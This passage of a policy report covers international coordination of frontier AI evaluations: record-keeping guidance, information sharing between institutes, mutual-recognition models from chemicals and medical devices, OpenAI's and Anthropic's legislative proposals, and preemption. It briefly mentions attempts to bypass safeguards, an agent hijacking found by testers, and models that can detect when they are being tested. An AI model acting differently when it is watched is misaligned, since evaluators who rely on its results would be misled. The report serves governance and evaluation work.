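The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a risk model (a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm), what to prioritise when money and time are short, how much to reveal about their methods, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

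Three institutes had proposed answers by July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advised evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. This would also help developers, whose staff would spend less time on tests that can't change anyone's decision. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about things like weapons-related test questions and jailbreak techniques.

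The question about report templates may matter most to developers, because if five institutes used one template, a developer could prepare the same background information for all of them. The members presumably couldn't agree because a rigid template might not suit both a multiple-choice test and a month of attacks on a model's safeguards.

### What a tester should record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science launched its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers. It includes advice on what to record so that others can interpret or repeat the work.

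| What to record | Why another institute needs it |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the test and exactly what it measures | To see whether the result answers its own question |
| Model version and the company that served it | The same model can perform differently on different providers' systems |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and similar settings | They can change the score |
| Prompts, including those tried and rejected | To judge whether the model had a fair chance to do its best |
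| Whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them | A refusal may hide an ability |
| Scoring rules, number of attempts and how they were combined | One success in ten attempts is a pass under some rules and a 10% score under others |
| Exact version of the test code | To run the same test or find a bug in it |
| Full logs of the model and of any AI judge | To check individual answers and grades |

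Even a complete record doesn't guarantee identical answers. A model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests from different users. Another institute that repeats the test should therefore expect a similar distribution of results over many attempts.

The guidance also covers how to avoid inflating scores by accident. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompts until a model does well on a set of questions may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. The Network suggests using a handful of questions to explore, 70–80% of the set to adjust the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. A set of 200 questions might be split into 4, 150 and 46. The final score would be fairer but less precise. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 46 questions, compared with 7 with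 all 200. The Network treats this split as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

When evaluators compare models, the Network wants them to score every answer by the same standard, but lets them prompt models differently if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best. It also advises them to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to find a faulty set-up, but an evaluator who assumed the developer was right might keep adjusting the test until a real disagreement disappeared.

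The guidance covers much less than a government's pre-deployment test. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave. UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra falls mostly into these categories. The Network says much of its advice applies to agents too, and plans to give them particular attention next.

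Developers may find the guidance more useful for meeting legal duties. The European Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid. A developer could ask its outside evaluator to keep the recommended records, then give them to the AI Office as evidence that its evaluations meet this requirement.

### What the UK and US institutes should share

UK AISI and CAISI have information that other members lack, because they test unreleased models and work closely with the companies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that before they share useful information with the Network, they ask whether it could contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. They would share the information if both answers were no, withhold it if either was yes, and otherwise decide case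 by case.

| Information | Benefit of sharing | Danger | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident | Similar expectations across countries, and faster progress for new institutes | Low | Share by default |
| Detailed test methods | More institutes can run the tests | Could show attackers how to draw out dangerous abilities | Case by case |
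| Test results, once the model is on sale | Wider agreement on what models can do | Could upset developers or point rivals to promising research | Case by case |
| Test results before release, or access to the model | Earlier warning and more trust between institutes | Valuable secrets could reach competitors | Withhold from the Network |
| Model weights, trade secrets and detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers | Could help others prepare for misuse of a stolen model | Theft, or exposure of a developer's weak points | Withhold from the Network |

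The institutes could still share some of the withheld information with a trusted ally. Sensitivity also depends on the level of detail, so a short summary of a result may be safe to share even when the full transcript would teach someone how to carry out an attack.

Thurnherr argues that sharing among institutes would ease the burden on developers, who might otherwise face "a complex web of divergent AISI expectations". But if institutes share too much, developers who help voluntarily may stop doing so. She also warns of a research monoculture, in which every institute relies on the same ideas and nobody checks them independently. The misnamed Intercode file is a small example of the correlated errors that can result.

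Her proposal sensibly guards against leaks, but it limits how many tests sharing could replace. A foreign institute is most likely to drop its own pre-deployment test if it can see detailed results before release, and she would withhold those from the Network. The institute could safely receive the testing standards, but it could use them only to run its own test. Sharing results after release could still prevent some repeated tests, though testing at that stage burdens developers less.

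### The effect on duplicate requests

Common test methods are worth having even if they don't eliminate any tests. In the cost model C = S + nT + wD, they mainly reduce T, the cost of serving each tester, and leave n, the number of testers, unchanged. Suppose five testers cost $200,000 each, and identical access requirements and report formats cut that cost by a quarter. The total falls from $1 million to $750,000. Refusing one tester would save slightly less, $200,000, and lose whatever that tester might have found.

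There is little sign of such savings yet. None of the joint exercises is known to have involved an unreleased model, so they neither replaced nor added any pre-deployment tests. The clearest known overlap between governments was when CAISI and UK AISI both tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability, and the July guidance doesn't fully cover such tests.

The Network could even increase the number of requests. It helps less experienced institutes learn to test, and some may then want to test unreleased models. Developers might prefer five skilled testers with the same requirements to two with different requirements, but five would be more work than two that already agreed.

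Each government is also free to draw its own conclusion from comparable results. Suppose UK AISI finds that a model can take over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and keeps all the records the Network recommends. Japan's institute could check the transcripts and accept the figure. It might still want to know whether the safeguards work in Japanese, or Japan's government might consider the risk unacceptable even though Britain's did not. The July guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and no member has to accept another's test instead of its own. A developer can offer the British record to the Japanese institute and ask it to test only what is missing, but the institute can still ask to repeat the whole test.

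## Proposals for one evaluation that several governments accept

Under mutual recognition, authorities agree to accept each other's tests or audits in place of their own. No governments are known to have such an agreement for frontier models. Chemicals regulators have had one since 1981, and five medical-device regulators share a single audit, so there is some evidence of its benefits and drawbacks.

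### The steps of mutual recognition

If Japan wants to rely on a British test of a model's hacking ability, the two governments first have to agree on what a proper test involves, so that the British test measures what Japan wants to know. Someone must then check that UK AISI is competent and follows the agreed rules. UK AISI runs the test and writes a report that contains everything Japan needs. Japan accepts the report and doesn't ask the developer for the same test again. The governments also have to agree on when Japan may reconsider, for instance if the developer changes the model or someone finds an error in the test.

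Little of this exists for frontier AI.

| Step | Does it exist for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Common requirements | Partly. The Network's guidance covers simple automated tests, but not attacks on safeguards or tests of agents |
| Approval of testers | Not across borders. California plans to approve and register some auditors for its own purposes |
| Shared report | No. The Network's members have not agreed on a template |
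| Acceptance by each authority | No. Every institute can ask for its own test, and Illinois can accept only a federal regime in place of its audit |
| Right to reopen the case | Yes, by default, because no government has given up its own tests |

A government can get some of the benefit of a shared evaluation while keeping the right to repeat a test. Medicines regulators call this reliance. Under the World Health Organization's definition, which *Reliance into Action* quotes, a regulator gives "significant weight" to another's assessment but still makes its own decision. Japan could rely on UK AISI in this way without a treaty, but a developer couldn't count on it, because Japan might ask for its own test of the next model.

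### Chemicals: one study for every member

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The system grew out of events in the 1970s, when some governments discovered that laboratories had submitted fraudulent safety studies, according to the OECD (2015). Member countries responded with the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, rules on how a laboratory plans, runs, records and archives a study. Inspectors can use the records to retrace a study long after it ended.

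Each country inspects the laboratories on its own territory and audits some of their studies. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries visit each national programme and watch it carry out a full inspection. Countries outside the OECD can join, but they must accept everyone else's data before anyone has to accept theirs. They become full participants only after a visit confirms that their inspections meet the standard.

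Once a laboratory in this system has tested a chemical by an agreed OECD method, no participating country can ask for the same study again. But governments can still interpret the results differently, require further tests if they need more information, and keep the chemical off their market. They can also refuse data on a type of product, such as pesticides, that inspectors in the laboratory's country don't cover.

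*Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimates that the OECD's whole chemicals programme produces net savings of more than €309 million a year. The programme also includes shared software and joint reviews, but nearly all the savings come from tests that companies don't have to repeat. Pesticides account for about two thirds of the savings.

The OECD modelled these savings from surveys; it did not measure them. Pesticide manufacturers reported that a full set of tests costs about €21.5 million, and the OECD assumed that they sell each new product in 3.5 regions of the world. It also estimated from the industry's answers that, without the system, each additional region would refuse 35% of the data. With 11 new pesticides a year, the annual saving is

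11 × €21.5m × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207m

If the regions would have refused only half as much data, the saving would be half as large. The OECD considers its assumed refusal rates conservative, since a country is unlikely to accept most data from unfamiliar methods. But the companies that supplied the estimates benefit from the system. The savings are probably large, even if the exact figure is doubtful.

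The same formula gives a much smaller saving for an AI model than for a pesticide, where the chemical system saves about €18.8 million. Suppose five governments want the same test of a model, each test costs the developer $200,000, and without an agreement the other four would each reject 35% of the first government's results. Mutual recognition would save 4 × 0.35 × $200,000, or $280,000 per release. The OECD's programme costs about €8.4 million a year to run. If a euro were worth one dollar, an AI programme with the same budget would need about 30 releases a year to pay for itself through avoided tests, and it would need more if the euro were worth more.

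A smaller programme could still be worthwhile, especially if it prevented delays. If a week's delay costs an illustrative $1 million, preventing one would save more than all the avoided tests in this example. Fewer repeat tests can also mean less harm to third parties. The OECD estimates that its programme saves about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals. In AI, each avoided repeat removes one opportunity for a model running without safeguards to attack a real organisation.

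### Medical devices: one audit for five regulators

Chemical studies test a product, as evaluations do, but the Medical Device Single Audit Program examines how a company works, which makes it closer to an AI audit. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States take part, while the EU and the UK are only observers, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

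A manufacturer hires a private auditing firm from an approved list to check its quality system, the procedures meant to keep its devices safe and consistent. According to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the auditors follow a fixed sequence of tasks, grade each failing from 1 to 5 and use a standard report. They carry out a full audit every three years and a partial one in each year between. The five regulators jointly assess the auditing firms every year and sometimes observe their audits.

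Each regulator then decides what to do with the report.

| Regulator | How it uses the audit | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | As part of the evidence for approving a device | Restrict its use for some devices |
| Brazil | In place of its own inspection before higher-risk devices go on sale | Ignore it if the manufacturer failed Brazil's last inspection |
| Canada | As a condition of a licence for all but the lowest-risk devices | Decide whether to grant the licence |
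| Japan | To excuse a factory from an on-site inspection | Inspect anyway if the report raises questions |
| United States | In place of routine inspections | Inspect when it suspects a problem, and before approving certain devices |

The audit also wouldn't replace the assessment of a device itself, because the manufacturer's quality system is only one of the things that regulators consider, according to *The Shape of Medical Devices Regulation in the United Kingdom*.

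The programme's trial, from 2014 to 2016, showed how hard it is to write one report for several authorities. In FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017), only 36 of 61 sampled reports (59%) were usable by all four regulators as a basis for decisions, against a target of more than 80%. Three of the four regulators met the target individually, and many of the inadequate reports became usable after the auditors supplied more information. The organisers had also planned to measure whether regulators drew the same conclusions from the same report, but they dropped this measure because the regulators applied different rules.

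The trial did not measure savings, and there seems to be no official figure for the programme's savings since then. Manufacturers were slow to volunteer. By the end of 2016, 161 sites had taken part, about half the target. Canada then made the audit compulsory from January 2019.

Kokavec, Meisami and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *Barrier to Entry* that the Canadian rule keeps small manufacturers out of the country. They cite reports that the audit often costs two to three times as much as Canada's old one, with annual certification costs of $35,000 to $80,000. Makers of an implant for sleep apnoea told them that Canada's market was too small to justify the effort. The three work in surgery and sleep medicine and want the implant for their patients, so they aren't neutral. Their claim that the audit burdens companies selling in only one market, because it covers five countries' rules, conflicts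 with the FDA's statement that auditors apply only the rules of countries where a company sells or intends to sell. The complaint about fixed costs is more convincing. Health Canada announced shorter audits for small companies in *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Reduction of Audit Times* (2018) after hearing from the industry, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

A compulsory shared evaluation could have the same effect in AI. A large developer might happily pay for one demanding test that five governments accept. A start-up that sells in one country would prefer that country's test and should probably be able to choose it.

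### Where the comparison with AI fails

An evaluation of an AI model may be harder to reuse than a pesticide study, because the model may behave differently in Portuguese and Japanese and its developer may change it within weeks. A pesticide is the same substance in Brazil and Japan and will be the same next year, so an accepted study of it may stay useful for a long time.

Recognition also takes time to set up. The medical-device trial began with 13 eligible auditing firms. Three years later, only three had completed every step, and the fastest took almost 16 months from applying to finishing the last of its three observed audits. A frontier model typically remains the leading model for about seven weeks, so governments would have to approve testers well before knowing which models the testers would examine.

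The chemical system depends on test methods that its members have agreed on. AI evaluators still disagree about theirs, and AI models, unlike chemicals, can detect that they are being tested. Recognition would also remove the benefit of a second opinion. In the earlier example of two independent testers, replacing both tests with one cuts the chance of finding a flaw from 84% to 60%.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Chemical inspectors can reconstruct a study from its records, but a foreign inspector couldn't do that with a classified test.

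The rules for laboratories are easier to copy. The OECD says its 1997 principles still work with new scientific methods because they govern how a laboratory carries out and records a test, without prescribing the test itself. Governments could likewise agree on rules for security, records and staff qualifications in AI testing while testers kept improving their methods. Governments could also share one audit of a developer more easily than one test of a model, because a developer's procedures for approving a release or reporting an incident change more slowly than its models.

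### Five ways to organise it

One institute could test models on behalf of all the others. OpenAI's plans come closest to this. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks the US government to make CAISI the world's leading institution for evaluating frontier models. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

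Other governments would mainly object to depending on Washington, which reportedly asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI. The case for US leadership is that the US has classified expertise, jurisdiction over most leading developers, and allies that could take part in the forum. OpenAI would also let developers give their models to other testers before or during CAISI's review, an important concession that helps allies only if the US government permits it. UK AISI would be a plausible alternative leader because it has more staff than CAISI and no large domestic developer to protect, but it needs American companies' consent to test their models.

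Institutes could divide the risks among themselves, with one testing for hacking, another for biological weapons and a third for failures in different languages. The Network's members come closest to proposing this, because they divided some of the tests this way in their joint exercises. Singapore ran the language tests, while UK AISI and others ran hacking tests. OECD countries have similarly shared the work of assessing more than 1,000 widely used chemicals.

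If only one institute tests for each danger, nobody may notice its mistakes, and the others may lose the skill to check its work. Some flaws also don't fit within one speciality, like the ones CAISI combined to hijack ChatGPT Agent. Supporters of dividing the work this way can answer that specialists would have time to build better tests. A second institute could still review the transcripts of tests for routine risks and run its own test for the most dangerous abilities.

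**A consortium of evaluators and developers.** Private evaluators, funded by all the developers, could test each model once and send the results to every government. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests several parts of this arrangement, though it doesn't propose an international consortium. Evaluators could draw on a common industry fund, and government agencies could rate them and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator.

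The objection is that the industry would still be paying for its own tests. A common fund removes an evaluator's reason to please any one company but not its reason to please the industry as a whole, so governments would need some control over the fund. Governments would also have to run any tests that use classified knowledge, or give selected private evaluators security clearances to do so.

**International standards.** Many organisations could run tests under this approach if they followed the same written rules. Kristina Fort has argued for standards on processes and management through the institutes' network. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications that turn existing standards into practical criteria for assessors. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that outside assessors could then produce clearer and more reusable evidence.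 The company hopes that national institutions will come to trust each other's work and recognise trusted evidence.

Appia could supply common requirements and perhaps a shared report, but it can't make a government accept the result. Critics could also object that developers would be helping to write the rules for judging them. Appia is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit best known for open-source software, so outsiders should be able to read the specifications and complain if they are too weak, and governments can refuse to adopt them. Another possible objection is that a standard would be out of date before anyone used it. Appia plans to write its specifications in modules, which should make them easier to update.

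**An international agency.** OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in their 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. Their proposed agency could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers followed safety standards. That year, UN secretary-general António Guterres also spoke in favour of an AI agency inspired by the atomic one.

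The International Atomic Energy Agency checks countries' nuclear material, which is scarce and physical, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in secret. Supporters of a similar agency for AI reply that training a frontier model still takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore conceivably check large training projects, but governments would first have to negotiate the agency's powers and decide what secrets to give it. Governments would also have to agree to accept the agency's results, or developers would have one more tester.

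OpenAI's later proposals are more modest. Its blueprint suggests that the existing network of institutes could, over time, help governments check whether agreed safeguards are working.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from government

Both companies published plans for American legislation in June 2026, and both accept that developers should face compulsory outside scrutiny. They disagree about what should happen after a bad result.

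OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, and access to classified computers and to other agencies' experts. When CAISI is ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, but it couldn't approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. The law would also set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

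Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have a legal deadline to test a model, and the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed it. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but a staff shortage at CAISI could let a dangerous model go untested. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by delaying the requirement until CAISI has enough capacity, though capacity can fall again after a budget cut. A better rule might let CAISI extend the deadline once if early results were alarming.

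Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI wants common standards so that audits can be used across jurisdictions, an approach close to the medical-device model. Firms certified by CAISI would periodically examine the most capable developers' internal use of AI, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

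Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make these dangers worse. At least one independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could publish most other concerns, including criticism of how the developer treated the evaluator. Anthropic suggests that government testers might eventually supplement or replace private evaluators.

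Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic wants a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offers lawmakers several options instead of one design. In one of them, a government agency could act if:

- the required reports or evaluation were missing
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards

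The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from deploying further covered models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The rule on time and access would be especially useful, because an evaluator given four days for a 20-day job would have recourse beyond complaining.

Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court or forbid it to act on its own judgement of the risk, and they could also require it to treat equally capable models alike. That month, Anthropic publicly disagreed with the US government's limits on its models, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*.

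OpenAI opposes a power to block releases because it thinks developers should remain responsible for their decisions and answer for them publicly. It also worries about slowing the gradual releases through which developers learn how people use a model. But having to answer publicly may not deter a company in a close race, and a catastrophe may be impossible to reverse. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restrictions imposed just before release don't slow the development of more capable models. A power to block releases would therefore also require checks on what developers do with unreleased models. Anthropic's plan includes some such checks by requiring risk reports to cover substantially riskier models that a company uses only internally.

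Anthropic supports a global system of independent and government testing, and OpenAI wants countries' rules to be compatible. Neither plan goes as far as mutual recognition, because neither would require a foreign government to accept the result of an American evaluation.

### Preemption: consolidation within one country

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would reduce overlap among California, New York and Illinois but not overlap with the UK or the EU. It would mostly save paperwork, because the state laws require little outside testing. For instance, if a federal law kept the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, a developer would file four a year with one agency instead of 12 with three states. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would also face a compulsory CAISI evaluation, which no state requires today.

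OpenAI's strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", is for states to pass similar laws that Congress then turns into a national standard that overrides them. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that a patchwork of laws would be hard to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety, particularly at small companies. He also thinks states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified systems. His point about expertise is strong, but his point about small companies is weaker because the current state laws exempt them from most duties.

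The main criticism of preemption is that Congress could remove working state rules before a federal system was ready. OpenAI would override the states only with a comprehensive federal framework "in place", but a framework could become law long before CAISI had the staff to test anything. Suppose Congress passed such a law in early 2027, cancelled the state laws at once and gave CAISI two years to prepare. California's current rules would disappear, the Illinois audits due in 2028 would never start, and the compulsory federal tests would begin in 2029. Unless the new federal reporting and audit duties took effect immediately, developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime than they have now.

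Anthropic wants stricter conditions. Under its proposal, Congress would override state laws only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only for the functions that the federal government takes over. Courts would resolve any doubt in favour of the states, and complying with federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI also opposes blanket legal protection for developers.

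Congress could avoid a gap in oversight by replacing state duties one at a time. For example, the state audit would end when the first federal audits were complete, and state incident reports would end when a federal office was ready to receive them. Illinois already has a less drastic alternative. It can treat compliance with an equivalent federal regime as compliance with its own law. If every state did the same, developers could follow one set of rules, and state laws would still apply if the federal system failed.

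### One release tested for three risks

Suppose an American developer plans to release a frontier model in the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. CAISI, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and the Japanese and Singaporean institutes all want to know whether it can attack computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or give harmful answers in languages other than English. If each body tested for all three risks, the developer would have to support 15 tests.

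| Risk | Tests that one institute could run for all | What would stay national |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacks on a simulated company network | Classified tests, such as the NSA's benchmark |
| Biological | Questions based on published science, and attempts to get past the safeguards | Tests based on secret knowledge about weapons |
| Multilingual | The same tasks in every language, run on shared software | Grading by people who know the language and local law |

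UK AISI could run the network attack test and give the other institutes its settings, scores and transcripts. CAISI would run its own classified test of hacking ability, which would also provide a second way to measure a serious risk. One institute could run the open biology tests, while the US and the UK each used their own classified questions. The two governments might exchange conclusions but tell the others only whether they had found a serious concern, which the others would have to take on trust. Singapore could run the language tasks, as it did for the Network.

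The developer would then support six tests instead of 15. At an assumed $70,000 per test, the cost would fall from $1.05 million to $420,000. The saving would be smaller if the classified tests cost more than the others, for instance because the developer had to install the model on a secure government network. All six could still run during the same two weeks if the US government didn't insist on going first.

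Most of the national work on languages would require nothing from the developer. Japanese graders can read saved answers without access to the model, and can discard a prompt that makes no sense under Japanese law. They would need a new run only if the shared tasks missed something important, such as a common form of fraud in Japan.

Different legal thresholds don't necessarily require new tests either. Suppose the shared evidence suggests that the model could cause $200 million of damage in a single cyberattack, without killing or injuring anyone. That is below the $1 billion threshold in the American state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act has no such figure, so the AI Office might still consider the risk serious. State authorities and the AI Office can use the same result and reach different decisions, as governments do with chemicals. The AI Office would also keep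 its power to evaluate the model itself if the shared report left a question unanswered.

The institutes would have to agree in advance on which changes make a result invalid. If the developer replaced its biology filter three weeks after release but left the underlying model unchanged, someone would have to repeat the attempts to get past the safeguards. The result of the network attack test would remain valid if UK AISI had run it with the safeguards off. If the developer retrained the model, all the results would be in doubt, and the institutes could start by repeating the tests on which the old version had come closest to a dangerous score.
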